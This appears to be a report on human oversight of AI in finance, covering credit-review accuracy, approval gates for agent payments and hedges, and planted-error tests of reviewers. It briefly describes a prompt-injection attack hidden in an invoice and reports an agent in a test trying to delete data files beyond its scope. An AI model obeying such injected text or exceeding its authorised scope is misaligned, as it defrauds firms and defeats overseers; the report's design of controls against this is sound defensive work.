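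| Share of decisions the model gets right | Wrong decisions per 1,000 | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to overturn a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 200 | 4 |
| 90% | 100 | 9 |
| 95% | 50 | 19 |

A reviewer who couldn't tell good decisions from bad ones and overturned a random 45% of the 1,000 decisions would correct about 45 bad ones and reverse about 405 good ones. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected the model's choice about 45% of the time when it was two grades ahead. They earned no less than people without AI, but they gave up most of what the model could have added.

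The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but some do more harm than others. Lending €10,000 to someone who never repays may cost the bank most of that sum. Refusing a reliable applicant costs the bank only the profit on the loan, though the applicant could lose a home. A bank might therefore accept a reviewer who wrongly overturns some approvals but also prevents a few large losses. Supervisors concerned about applicants may weigh the errors differently.

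Reviewers can also find out later whether the customers they approved repaid, but they never learn whether those they refused would have. A loan officer who is much too strict could believe for years that their judgement is excellent, because the only mistakes they can see are loans they approved. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they could not judge their own decisions or the AI's without feedback on both.

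The table suggests sending reviewers the cases where the model does worst. A model that is right 90% of the time overall might be right only 60% of the time near the cut-off between approval and refusal. A reviewer needs to be only slightly selective to help with those cases. In a case study of lending, the research institute HIIG reached a compatible conclusion, describing human judgement as indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

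That rule would miss some errors, because wrong data can produce a score far from the cut-off. For example, if the software has attached another person's unpaid debt to an applicant's file, the score may be far too low to look ambiguous. The lender should therefore also send reviewers the applications with conflicting information, such as an income that doesn't match the payslip, however clear the score.

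### What a reviewer can add

Reviewers are best placed to correct a model when they know a relevant fact that it did not use. For example, an applicant may have missed three payments because their former employer went bankrupt, then started a secure new job last week. A model that uses only the missed payments will give a low score, but a loan officer who has read the new employment contract has a good reason to override it. A loan officer who knows only about the missed payments has no more information than the model and will probably weigh it less consistently.

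Reviewers also need to know which facts the model has already used. If the loan officer raises the applicant's rating because of the new job, without realising that the model had used the new salary, the officer counts the same fact twice. A list of the model's inputs beside the score would prevent this mistake. It could also reveal an error in the data, such as a debt still listed as unpaid years after the applicant repaid it.

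The SCHUFA case shows why a lender may struggle to provide such a list. If an outside agency calculates the score and keeps its factors secret, the bank's reviewer can override the score but can't check it. Of the four conditions of effective control, the reviewer has the authority and the technical means but lacks information. More time would help only if the reviewer could use it to ask the agency or the applicant.

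The applicant is often the best source of new facts. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person who contests an automated decision can also give their point of view, so the reviewer may learn something that was not in the file. Reviewing contested refusals could therefore correct more errors per hour than routinely checking every score. Reviewing only these would miss people who don't know they can object or who give up after the first refusal, so a lender would still need to look at some uncontested refusals.

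When reviewers consider information that only a person can judge, their prejudices can also affect the decision. In the interviews, professionals said they were better than AI at assessing an applicant's specific situation and "soft" qualities. In the experiment, German and Italian professionals each preferred applicants of their own nationality. A reviewer who overrides a score because an applicant "seemed trustworthy" may be responding to real evidence of trustworthiness or just to the applicant's similarity to themselves.

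A lender can make the difference easier to see by asking for the fact behind each override. A colleague can check "New permanent contract, seen on 3 March" but not "Good impression". The software could require such an entry before it accepts an override, but it should also require one for confirming the score, because otherwise a busy reviewer can avoid extra work by agreeing. The lender can then compare overrides across groups of applicants, as experts consulted by Gaudeul and colleagues suggested, and check later whether the loans performed well. These checks don't test whether reviewers would notice deliberately planted errors.

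Employers also influence reviewers. The professionals in the interviews saw themselves as representing their company and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override AI. If a bank tells its staff to follow the score unless they have strong reasons not to, most will probably follow it, so the bank should say what counts as a strong reason.

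### Checks before the final decision

*Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Business Times, quotes Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the EU. In May 2026, she said that humans should check AI-supported credit assessments at several points, not only at the end of a long chain of AI processes. She also said that more complex models need more human control, so that banks can explain the outcomes to their supervisors. She made these remarks in an interview, and they do not bind banks as a formal guideline might.

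Her advice makes sense when one AI system's output becomes the next one's input. Suppose one system reads an applicant's payslip, a second works out whether they can afford the loan and a third recommends a decision. The first misreads a monthly income of €3,200 as €2,300. The loan would cost €900 a month, which is 28% of the real income but 39% of the misread one. If the bank's limit is 35%, the last system recommends a refusal. A reviewer at the end sees 39% and a limit of 35%, and correctly concludes that the refusal follows the rules.

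A person can catch the mistake in a few seconds by comparing the payslip with the extracted income. The check is easy because it has a right answer, unlike predicting whether the applicant will repay, and it happens before the error affects other figures. The bank could make it an approval gate by having the software hold any application whose extracted and declared incomes differ, and calculate affordability only after a person has confirmed the right number.

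The EBA accepts more automation for tasks such as checking customers' identities and detecting fraud. Alain Otaegui, a digital finance expert at the EBA, said banks could already automate these tasks to a fairly high degree but should retain "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". Merkeviciute was concerned about false positives in fraud detection, which are legitimate transactions or customers that the system flags. A person who watches only the total number of alerts would not notice that a particular customer's account had been frozen by mistake, so the bank also needs a way for that customer to reach someone who can unfreeze it.

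Multiple checks take more staff time, and some banks are planning to employ fewer people. According to the same Bloomberg report, HSBC was considering cutting about 20,000 jobs on the assumption that AI would let it shrink its middle and back offices, where much of this checking happens. If a lender receives 1,000 applications a day and staff spend two minutes on each of four checks, the work takes about 133 hours a day, or 18 people working seven and a half hours each. If the software sends them only the 10% of applications with uncertain scores or conflicting data, two people could do the work, or the same 18 could spend about 20 minutes on each check, long enough to telephone the applicant.

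## How can a payment or trade proposed by an AI agent be held for approval?

An AI agent with access to a payment system could read an invoice, decide to pay it and send the money within seconds, leaving nobody time to object. A firm can prevent this by never giving the agent the means to pay. Instead, the agent submits a proposal, and separate software refuses it, carries it out or holds it for a person. If the person approves it, another service checks that the payment matches what they approved, then sends it.

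The approval gate has to be outside the agent because agents have tried to exceed their authorised scope in tests. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes one such test at a large life insurer, in which an agent tried to delete data files.

### An agent without a payment credential

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to process its suppliers' invoices. The agent has to read the company's purchasing records, but it does not need the payment credential, the password or digital key that the company's bank accepts as proof of a valid instruction. If the agent has the credential and its written instructions tell it to ask before paying more than $50,000, the review is only procedural, because it depends on the agent following those instructions. A fraudster could trick the agent into paying by hiding a sentence in an invoice that says the finance director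 has already approved the payment, an attack called prompt injection. An agent without the credential might still act on that sentence, but it could only submit a bad proposal.

The company also has to look for other ways an agent could send or redirect money. An agent that works through an employee's web browser may be able to use a banking session the employee left open. An agent that can edit the list of suppliers could replace a supplier's account number with a fraudster's, and the next payment a person approved to that supplier would go to the fraudster. The FSB's draft of June 2026 recommends "least privilege", meaning that agents and their sub-agents get only the permissions their tasks require. The invoice agent could then read the supplier list but not change it.

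The draft also suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems and having a person carry out the transaction. If that person retypes the agent's proposal into a payment screen, the company risks the kind of error that produced Citigroup's $81 trillion credit. A safer design would have a person approve the proposal and software send it unchanged.

### Deny, execute or escalate

The agent submits its proposal as a set of separate fields. For a $2 million invoice, these might be the supplier's reference number, the account number, the amount, the currency, the invoice number, the due date, the agent's identifier and the name of the employee it is working for. Software can compare each field with the company's records, which it could not reliably do with a sentence like "pay the March invoice as usual".

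An ordinary program, which the agent cannot change, then applies the company's rules. This policy check has three possible results.

| Result | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Deny | The payee is on a sanctions list, or the company has already paid the invoice |
| Execute | The amount is under $10,000 and the company has used the same account for at least a year |
| Escalate | The supplier's bank details changed in the last 30 days, or a fact that the rules need is missing |

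The program should take its facts from the company's records rather than from the agent, because a manipulated agent could give the wrong date for the last change to an account number. A second AI model also should not be able to release payments after reading the agent's explanation, because text that misled the first model might also mislead the second. The company could still use a second model to pick out extra payments for a person to review.

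The amount alone is a poor guide to which proposals need a person's approval. In its response to the FSB's consultation, JPMorgan Chase suggests that firms consider an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and external impact when deciding where an agent should stop. By those criteria, a $5 million transfer between two of a company's own accounts may need less attention than a $40,000 payment to a new overseas account, which the company might never recover.

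The daily limit on total payments to each payee stops employees from splitting a large payment. It matters for agents too, because an agent that is refused may try another way to finish its task. The program should also suspend an agent after several refusals.

### While the proposal waits

When the program escalates a proposal, the system saves it in a database with the facts the program used and the agent's progress on the task. The agent can then stop running and resume the task when an answer arrives, even if that takes three days and its computer restarts in the meantime. Without this record, a restarted agent might begin the task again and submit the same invoice twice.

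The agent must not be able to edit a saved proposal. Otherwise, the amount or the account number could change while someone is reading the evidence for the earlier version. If the supplier sends a corrected invoice for $1.9 million, the agent has to submit a new proposal, and the system withdraws the old one.

### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer's screen should show the saved fields themselves, because the payment will use those values. An agent's summary might describe a routine payment to a regular supplier and leave out the new account number, perhaps because its instructions didn't mark the change as important.

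The evidence should also come from outside the agent. For the $2 million payment, the system could fetch the original invoice, the purchase order, the delivery record, and the old and new account numbers, along with when the account number was changed and who entered the change. It should fetch the same types of documents for every payment, because an agent that chose them could leave out the one that revealed the problem.

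The FSB's draft suggests that firms record an agent's reasoning at each decision point, the tools and data it used, and the outcome. If the surrounding software records which tools the agent used, that log is good evidence of what the agent did. The agent writes the reasoning itself, so a reviewer shouldn't treat it as confirmation that the payment is correct.

Documents that don't come from the agent can also be false. If a fraudster wrote to the company in the supplier's name and an employee updated the supplier list, every record on the screen will show the fraudster's account. The reviewer then needs to call the supplier on a number the company had before the change. The software can require the reviewer to log the call before approving, but it cannot verify that the call took place. A reviewer with a hundred proposals waiting may be tempted to skip the call.

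The employee who told the agent to make a payment should not be the only person who approves it, because they would be checking their own work. The approver should also approve or reject the payment on a separate screen, using a credential that the agent cannot use. If the agent can click "approve" in the approver's browser, it can approve its own payments.

### One approval, one payment

The approval covers one payee, one account and one amount, and it expires at a fixed time. To enforce this, the system can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the fields of the proposal. Changing even one digit of the account number produces a different code. The approver signs the code with their credential, so nobody can use the signature to approve a different payment.

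A separate execution service holds the payment credential. Before paying, it recalculates the code and checks the signature and the expiry time. It also rechecks any facts that may have changed since the review. For example, an employee may have paid the invoice by hand, or the supplier's account number may have changed again. In either case, the service should send the proposal back to the policy check without paying.

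Making sure the company pays only once takes some care. Suppose the service sends the $2 million instruction and the connection fails before the bank replies. The service has no way to determine whether the bank received it. If it resends the instruction twice and all three copies arrive, the company pays $6 million on a single approval.

To avoid this, the service marks the approval as used before it sends anything, and gives the instruction a unique reference. If the connection fails, the service can ask the bank about that reference, or resend the instruction with the same reference so that the bank can discard any duplicate. This works only if the bank checks references. If it doesn't, the service should stop and leave a person to find out whether the money was sent.

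### Why the supplier payment can wait

The $2 million payment is a good candidate for human approval because waiting costs so little. If the company owes interest of 8% a year on late invoices, a day's delay costs:

**$2,000,000 × 8% ÷ 365 ≈ $438**

If a telephone call would reveal any fraud and the company would never recover a stolen payment, a one-day delay is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is more than about 1 in 4,600. A recent change of bank details is a common feature of invoice fraud, so the real chance is probably much higher.

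Waiting can be more expensive. If the delay made the company miss a 2% discount for early payment, it would lose $40,000, so the delay would be justified only if the chance of fraud were above 1 in 50. When a discount is at stake, the company should have someone make the call before it expires.

If nobody answers by a deadline, such as the end of the next working day, the proposal should lapse and no money should move. The evidence behind a proposal becomes less reliable with age, and someone clearing a long backlog may approve old requests without reading them. The agent can submit a new proposal with current evidence. The system should alert a second approver before the deadline so that a valid invoice doesn't go unpaid because one person is on holiday. It should also count lapsed proposals separately from rejected ones, since a lapse may only mean that nobody was available.

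### A hedge approved four minutes late

A proposed trade can become wrong while it waits for approval, even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose an investment fund holds $50 million of shares, and at 10:00 its AI agent proposes selling 200 stock-index futures to protect them against a fall. The index is at 5,000 and each contract is worth $50 times the index, so 200 contracts cover the full $50 million. The policy check escalates the proposal to the fund manager because of its size. The manager approves it at 10:04, when the index has fallen to 4,990.

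The shares have already lost about $100,000 (10 points × $50 × 200 contracts), and a hedge at the new price can't recover that loss. The manager might still want the hedge, but their decision was about a sale at 5,000. An approval to sell 200 contracts with no price limit would let the service sell at 4,990 or 4,900.

The approval therefore needs a price limit. It could allow the service to sell up to 200 contracts at 4,995 or better, and expire at 10:05. If the price were 4,990, the service would send the proposal back to the manager with the new price instead of selling. The limit prevents a sale at a price the manager did not accept, but it leaves the fund unprotected. If the market fell by another 1% before the manager replied, the fund would lose about another $500,000 that the hedge would have offset.

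A rough formula shows how far the price is likely to move during a delay:

**typical move ≈ typical daily move × √(minutes waited ÷ minutes in the trading day)**

The table applies it to a market that typically moves 1% over a trading day of 390 minutes.

| Wait | Typical move | Change in value of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.05% | $25,000 |
| 4 minutes | 0.10% | $51,000 |
| 30 minutes | 0.28% | $139,000 |
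| 2 hours | 0.55% | $277,000 |

These moves can go in either direction. If the agent proposed the hedge for a reason unrelated to the day's news, such as a routine review of the fund's positions, the delay is about as likely to help as to hurt, so it adds risk without making the fund worse off on average. If the agent proposed the hedge because bad news had just come out, other traders would probably be selling too, and the delay would be more likely to cost the fund money. The formula also assumes that prices are equally volatile all day, but they move in bursts and can change more in the four minutes after an announcement than in an hour at midday.

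The same calculation can help the fund choose a price limit. If price moves follow a normal distribution, a limit five points below the original price would block the sale about one time in six after a four-minute wait. A limit ten points below would block it about one time in 40, but the fund could lose twice as much on a sale at the limit.

The execution service has to recheck the fund's position as well as the price. If another manager sold $10 million of the shares at 10:02, only 160 contracts are needed, and selling all 200 would leave the fund with a $10 million bet on a falling market. An approval for "up to 200" lets the service sell the smaller number without a second approval. The order then goes through the broker's pre-trade controls like any other.

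Letting an unanswered hedge proposal lapse is much less safe than letting a payment lapse, because the fund remains exposed. The system could pass the proposal to a second manager after one minute. If the fund regularly needs hedges faster than anyone can respond, it will have to give the agent a mandate to trade within limits that people set in advance.

### Singapore's proposed safeguards

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for controlling agents at the moment they act. MAS worked on it with financial institutions and technology companies, and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) calls it industry-developed. SAFR applies to agents that can act on their own, and Fintech News Singapore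 gives the examples of initiating payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit applications.

According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR covers what an agent has authority to do, how a firm assesses a proposed action before it takes effect, and what records the firm keeps. For the manufacturer's invoice agent, the authority would include read-only access to the supplier list, and the assessment would be the policy check that denies, executes or escalates each proposed action.

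The records should help a firm review what happened and correct any outcome it didn't intend. After a mistaken $2 million payment, for example, the firm would want to see the proposal, the rules in force that day, the evidence shown to the reviewer and the bank's reply.

SAFR is based on the premise that agents increasingly work at a speed "beyond practical human intervention", in the words of Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. This premise supports automatic checks more strongly than human approval, but SAFR covers both. Before an action takes effect, a firm can authorise it automatically or trigger human review.

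A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes runtime control as a shift away from static oversight of the model. A company that tested its invoice agent in January can't be sure what the agent will do with a new kind of fraudulent invoice in March, but a rule that escalates every recent change of bank details will still apply.

Financial firms in Singapore can choose whether to use SAFR. Baker McKenzie notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not indicate what rules may follow. Firms may well still take it seriously, because their regulator helped to write it.

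### What the FSB changed between June and October

The FSB's recommendations on agents are also voluntary. Its June draft came out when many firms were still experimenting. CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported actively using AI agents. More than half of those users, 29% of all respondents, were running pilots.

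The draft warned that agents could depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly. It suggested that firms define which actions an agent may never take and which need human approval, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's original scope. It also suggested an audit trail for agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money.

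The FSB published the final report on 15 October 2026 and said it had strengthened the recommendations on agents in response to feedback and growing interest from financial institutions. The table shows the changes CNA reports.

| Subject | June draft | October final report |
|---|---|---|
| When an agent must ask | Human approval "at appropriate checkpoints", including for transactions above a set value | Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval |
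| Higher-risk uses | Oversight should suit the risk, autonomy and complexity of the use | More intensive human oversight will be critical |
| How firms should think of agents | Adapt staff controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways |

The new wording on triggers fits the two worked examples better than a value threshold does. A rule based only on value would treat the $2 million payment the same whether the supplier's account was ten years old or three days old. A risk-based trigger can respond to the change of account if someone writes that condition into the policy check.

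Dropping the phrase "synthetic employees" was also sensible, although employees and agents both need an identity, a manager and limited access. An employee with a $10,000 payment limit can make only so many payments in a day, but 100 copies of an agent, each with the same limit, could together send $1 million almost at once. A bank that runs many copies therefore needs a limit on their combined total.

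An agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to the final report quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A firm that connects its invoice agent to a new banking tool should therefore check again that the agent cannot make payments without going through the gate.

### What JPMorgan Chase says about its own controls

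JPMorgan told the FSB in July 2026 that it was building a control framework to support more advanced agents later. Most of its response describes what firms should consider doing, so it is better evidence of the bank's plans than of controls already in use. The bank says that many practices for governing agents are still new and that firms do not yet apply them uniformly.

The plans resemble the approval gate described above. JPMorgan says that checks before deployment may not be enough for agents with more autonomy or risk, and that firms should then consider authorising actions "at the point of action". Firms might forbid some actions and require approval from one or two people for others. The bank considers human approval an important safeguard, particularly for irreversible or high-impact actions. It adds that human review may have practical limits when several agents work together, so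 firms may also need automatic controls.

JPMorgan advises firms to avoid implicit trust between agents and to record who authorised an action and how that authority changed as it passed between agents. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to $50,000 and asks a treasury agent, which may spend up to $500,000, to pay a $300,000 bill. A policy check based only on the treasury agent's limit would let the payment through. The check should apply the purchasing agent's lower limit, because that agent made the original request.

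The bank asked the FSB for example practices instead of fixed technical requirements, arguing that different agents need different controls. The bank has an obvious interest in flexible guidance, but its argument has some merit, since an agent that summarises research needs far less control than one that proposes payments. Regulators can still require a result without specifying the technology. The SEC did this when it required brokers to have direct and exclusive control of their trading checks, and a regulator could similarly require that no agent be able to release a payment by itself.

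JPMorgan also notes that a firm using another company's agent may depend on that company for information and technical controls. An external gate reduces this dependence because the manufacturer can check the payee, account and amount without knowing how the agent's model works, as long as it runs the gate itself and keeps the payment credential.

According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI as human oversight*, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, described plans to deploy agents in 2026 that could run autonomously for hours. He said security concerns still ruled out corporate use of longer-running agents.

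An agent that runs for hours may reach an approval gate at two in the morning. JPMorgan says agents should, where appropriate, be able to pause, return to a known safe state or hand the work to a person. It also says firms should assess whether an agent can avoid repeated retries that make an error worse. The invoice agent could leave the $2 million payment waiting and process other invoices overnight. It should not tell the supplier the money is on its way, or start any other task that assumes the payment has gone through.

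## How can a firm tell when human review has stopped working?

An invoice agent that works through the night can leave its reviewer a long queue in the morning. The approval gate holds every payment until the reviewer approves it, but a reviewer who speeds up to clear the queue may miss errors. The gate still works and the log still shows a name beside each payment, so the firm won't notice the problem unless it checks. It can compare the amount of work with the hours available for review, and test whether reviewers catch errors it has deliberately put in the queue.

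### A hundred cases and six hours

Suppose a bank uses an agent to pay invoices for its business customers. The agent proposes 2,000 payments a day, and the policy check escalates 5% of them, or 100 cases. A proper review takes six minutes on average, including the occasional phone call, so reviewing all 100 cases takes ten hours. The bank has one reviewer, who can spend six hours a day on them.

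If the reviewer keeps to six minutes a case, they clear 60 a day and the queue grows by 40. After two working weeks, 400 payments are waiting and a new one will wait almost seven working days. If the reviewer clears all 100 instead, the time per case falls to 3.6 minutes. A manager who watches only the queue will prefer this, since no payment is late. But the reviewer has to cut something to save that time, most likely the phone calls, which take longest.

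Letting old proposals lapse doesn't solve the problem. If proposals lapsed at the end of the next working day, at least 40 a day would soon do so. The agent would resubmit them with fresh evidence, and they would join the next day's 100. The queue would look short because each resubmitted case counts as new, but suppliers would still wait just as long for their money.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists ways that systems of several agents can fail, including oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. The invoice example shows that this can happen with only one agent, and the bank could have predicted the shortfall before switching it on.

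One response is to slow the agent down. At 1,200 proposals a day, the same 5% produces 60 cases, which the reviewer can handle. The software could also stop the agent from starting new invoices whenever 60 cases are already waiting. That works well for a temporary rush, but if 2,000 invoices arrive every day, the backlog builds up in the agent's queue instead of the reviewer's.

Hiring another reviewer gives the bank 12 hours of review time a day for ten hours of work. It needs the spare two hours because some days are busier than others. If each payment had an independent 5% chance of escalation, the day's total would exceed 120 escalations about one day in 50. Real escalations arrive in clusters, for instance when a large supplier changes banks and all its invoices trigger the same rule, so totals above 120 will be more common.

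The bank could also narrow the triggers. If the policy check escalated 2.5% of payments, the reviewer would have 50 cases and an hour to spare, but someone would have to choose which 50 payments a day to stop reviewing. Since the amount alone is a poor guide to risk, the bank might drop a rule that escalates every payment above $50,000 and keep the one for recent changes of bank details. The reviewer could use part of the spare hour to check five of the newly released payments at random, because otherwise the bank would never find out whether the old rule had been catching anything.

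The software can assign each reviewer no more than 60 cases a day and send the 61st to a manager, who then has to slow the agent, find more staff or change the rules. Any of these is better than leaving the choice to a tired reviewer.

### What the reviewers cost

The manager may not want to find more staff, because anyone looking for savings will look at the reviewers first. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, made up another 20% to 25%. On those figures, halving the price of the model would cut variable costs by 10% to 12.5%, while halving the oversight would cut them by 35% or more.

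The article is an opinion piece by Wei You Pan of MongoDB, a software company that may gain if banks run more agents. Its finding concerns a single use, and paying invoices could have quite different costs. At $60 an hour, the ten hours of review in the example cost $600 a day, or $6 for each escalated payment. The review therefore pays for itself if it stops one $40,000 fraud about every 67 working days, or roughly three months.

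Whether human review works depends on how many bad payments the reviewers catch, which the cost figures don't show. Pan similarly calls for evidence on where intervention catches material problems and where it only adds delay. He also accepts that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. That seems reasonable, but the bank shouldn't count such a checkpoint as protection against fraud.

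### What repeated approval does to a reviewer

Suppose one in 200 escalated payments is wrong. A reviewer who handles 60 cases a day will see a wrong one about every three days, and someone who approved everything without reading would still be right 99.5% of the time.

Staff who review money-laundering alerts can face a similar problem. A search for something rare will produce mostly false alarms unless the software almost never flags an innocent case. In an invented example, software examines 100,000 transfers, of which 100 are suspicious. It flags 90 of the suspicious transfers and 1% of the innocent ones. That 1% is 999 transfers, so about 92% of the 1,089 alerts are false. A stricter rule might cut the false alerts to 100 but find only 70 of the suspicious transfers. The bank would have to decide whether sparing its staff about 900 reviews is worth missing another 20 suspicious transfers.

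People who keep approving an agent's requests can stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this approval fatigue. It is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and some of its evidence about agents comes from programmers' accounts of their own experience. It therefore can't show how quickly a payments reviewer would tire, but it does suggest what to look for. Experienced developers who oversaw coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. A payments reviewer might similarly read only the agent's summary, or trust a green tick beside "invoice matched". Such shortcuts nearly always give the right answer, so the reviewer has little reason to stop using them.

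People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. The bank could ask the reviewer to record whether a change of account looks genuine, and only then show what the agent recommended. This takes longer, so it probably makes sense only for the riskiest cases.

Using automation for a long time can also weaken the skills a reviewer needs. Someone who used to process invoices may remember that a certain supplier never bills in euros, but may forget it after two years of pressing "approve". A new employee never learned it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that preserves their expertise. At the bank, each reviewer could process a few invoices a day from scratch and compare the results with the agent's. This would take up some of the six hours but give the bank an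 independent check on the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI models on people's responses, so careless approvals could reinforce a model's mistakes. A bank could create a similar loop without training a model. If reviewers stop reading the payments escalated under a particular rule and approve them all, a manager may see that none are rejected, conclude that the rule is useless, and remove it.

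### Override rates, review times and queues

That manager was relying on the override rate, the share of escalated proposals that reviewers reject or change. It depends on the agent as well as the reviewers:

**override rate = (share wrong × share of those caught) + (share right × share of those rejected by mistake)**

Suppose 1% of one bank's escalated payments are wrong and its reviewers catch 80% of them. At another bank, 4% are wrong and the reviewers catch 20%. If nobody rejects a valid payment, both banks have an override rate of 0.8%. But out of every 1,000 escalated payments, the first bank lets two wrong ones through and the second lets through 32.

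A falling rejection rate is just as hard to interpret, because the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have grown tired. A high rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. The bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often rejected the model's choice but earned no more by doing so.

Average time per case can be misleading. An average of 3.6 minutes over 100 cases could mean that the reviewer rushed them all, or that they spent one minute on each of 90 simple cases and 27 minutes on each of the ten difficult ones, which may be sensible. The bank should therefore look at the times for similar cases. If a change of bank details requires a phone call and someone approved one in 40 seconds, they almost certainly didn't make the call. The bank could also compare the first hour of a shift with the last. Setting a minimum time achieves little, since a reviewer can open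 a case and do something else until the time has passed.

Queue age, or how long cases have been waiting, shows whether the bank has enough reviewers for the way they currently work. A short queue can mean that the bank has plenty of reviewers or that they are approving cases without reading them. An average can also hide a few old cases that reviewers avoid because they are hard. The bank should look at the oldest cases and count a resubmitted proposal's age from its first submission.

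| Measure | Good explanation | Bad explanation | What helps to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low override rate | The agent makes few mistakes | Reviewers miss the mistakes | The share of planted errors caught |
| Short time per case | The cases are simple | Reviewers skip checks | Times for similar cases, and records of calls and documents opened |
| Young queue | There are enough reviewers | Reviewers rush, or old cases lapse and return as new | Time per case, and age since first submission |
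| High share of planted errors caught | Reviewers notice faults | The planted errors are too easy, or reviewers reject too much | Results for each kind of error, and the number of valid payments rejected |

### Planting errors in the queue

The bank can find out what share of errors its reviewers catch by putting proposals with known faults into the queue and counting the rejections. A team outside the reviewers' department would prepare them. One might be an invoice the customer has already paid, and another might have an account number that doesn't match the contract. The faulty proposals have to arrive by the same route as real ones and look the same on the screen.

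The execution service keeps a list of the planted proposals and blocks payment on them, even with a valid approval. In case that list is wrong, the account numbers in the planted proposals should belong to the bank itself. A careful reviewer will phone the supplier about a change of account, so the testers need to invent a supplier and answer its phone. The bank should tell reviewers that it runs these tests, but not which cases are tests, and should tell them afterwards what they missed.

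If they catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 80%. A sample of 50 is small, however, and the true rate could be quite a bit higher or lower. A common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

**interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

Here *p* is the share caught (0.8), *n* is the number of planted errors (50) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The resulting range is about 67% to 89%. The table shows how the range narrows with more tests.

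| Planted errors caught | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 25 | 80% | 61% to 91% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

With one planted error a day, the bank needs ten weeks to reach 50. If the reviewers catch only 35 in the next ten weeks, that is weak evidence that they have become careless, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four even if nothing had changed. A drop to 25 would be much harder to attribute to chance. The bank should decide beforehand what result will make it act, or it will be tempted to explain away a bad one.

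The estimate can also help a firm interpret the ambiguous override rate. Suppose reviewers rejected eight of 1,000 real proposals, and all eight were wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, there were probably about ten bad payments, of which two got through. If they catch 20%, there were probably about 40, of which 32 got through. A catch rate between 67% and 89%, the range around the 80% estimate, would mean that between one and four got through, before allowing for chance in the eight rejections.

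All this assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, which may well be false. A fraudster tries to make a false invoice convincing, while a busy tester may just change a few digits. Testers can base their cases on frauds and mistakes the bank discovered too late, but they can't plant a kind of error nobody has thought of.

The bank should look at each kind of error separately. Suppose 25 of the 50 planted errors were duplicate invoices and 25 were changed account numbers, and the reviewers caught all the duplicates but only 15 of the changed numbers. The overall catch rate is still 80%, but the reviewers missed 40% of the more dangerous kind. The bank must also count the valid payments that reviewers reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 50 planted errors.

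Testing reviewers with planted errors may change how they work. If one in 200 escalated payments is wrong, reviewers who check 100 a day will see one real error every two days on average. Planting one more each day triples the number of errors they see, which probably keeps them more alert. This helps if the tests continue all year. A bank that tests for only one month will measure its reviewers when they are most suspicious, and may overestimate how well they do in the other eleven.

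The bank can use the missed cases to find out what has gone wrong. It could give them, mixed with valid ones, to a rested colleague who uses the same screen and has plenty of time. If the colleague finds most of the errors, the original reviewers probably lacked time or had stopped concentrating. If the colleague misses them too, the screen may not show the facts needed to spot them. Hiring more reviewers would help in the first situation but do little in the second. If reviewers say they spotted an error but didn't feel able to reject a big customer's payment, the bank has a problem with reviewers' authority, which neither more staff nor a better screen would fix.

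Regulators already test software in a similar way. A-Team Insight reports that the FCA has built a tool that uses synthetic data to check firms' sanctions screening, including whether their systems recognise inexact name matches and how they handle false positives. A bank could also test its staff by letting a synthetic match pass through to the person who decides whether it is genuine.

A lender can use planted errors to test whether reviewers compare an applicant's stated income with the payslip, but not whether they correctly judge who will repay.

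### The FCA's warning about false comfort

The UK regulator, the FCA, raised similar concerns in *AI in financial services* (October 2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision, its contact with the industry and its AI testing programmes. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), a law firm's summary, the FCA warned that adding human review does not automatically reduce risk. Firms can rely too heavily on manual checks and take false comfort from them while problems with the model or its governance remain. The FCA also warned against oversight that becomes a box-ticking exercise instead of a real challenge to the system's output.

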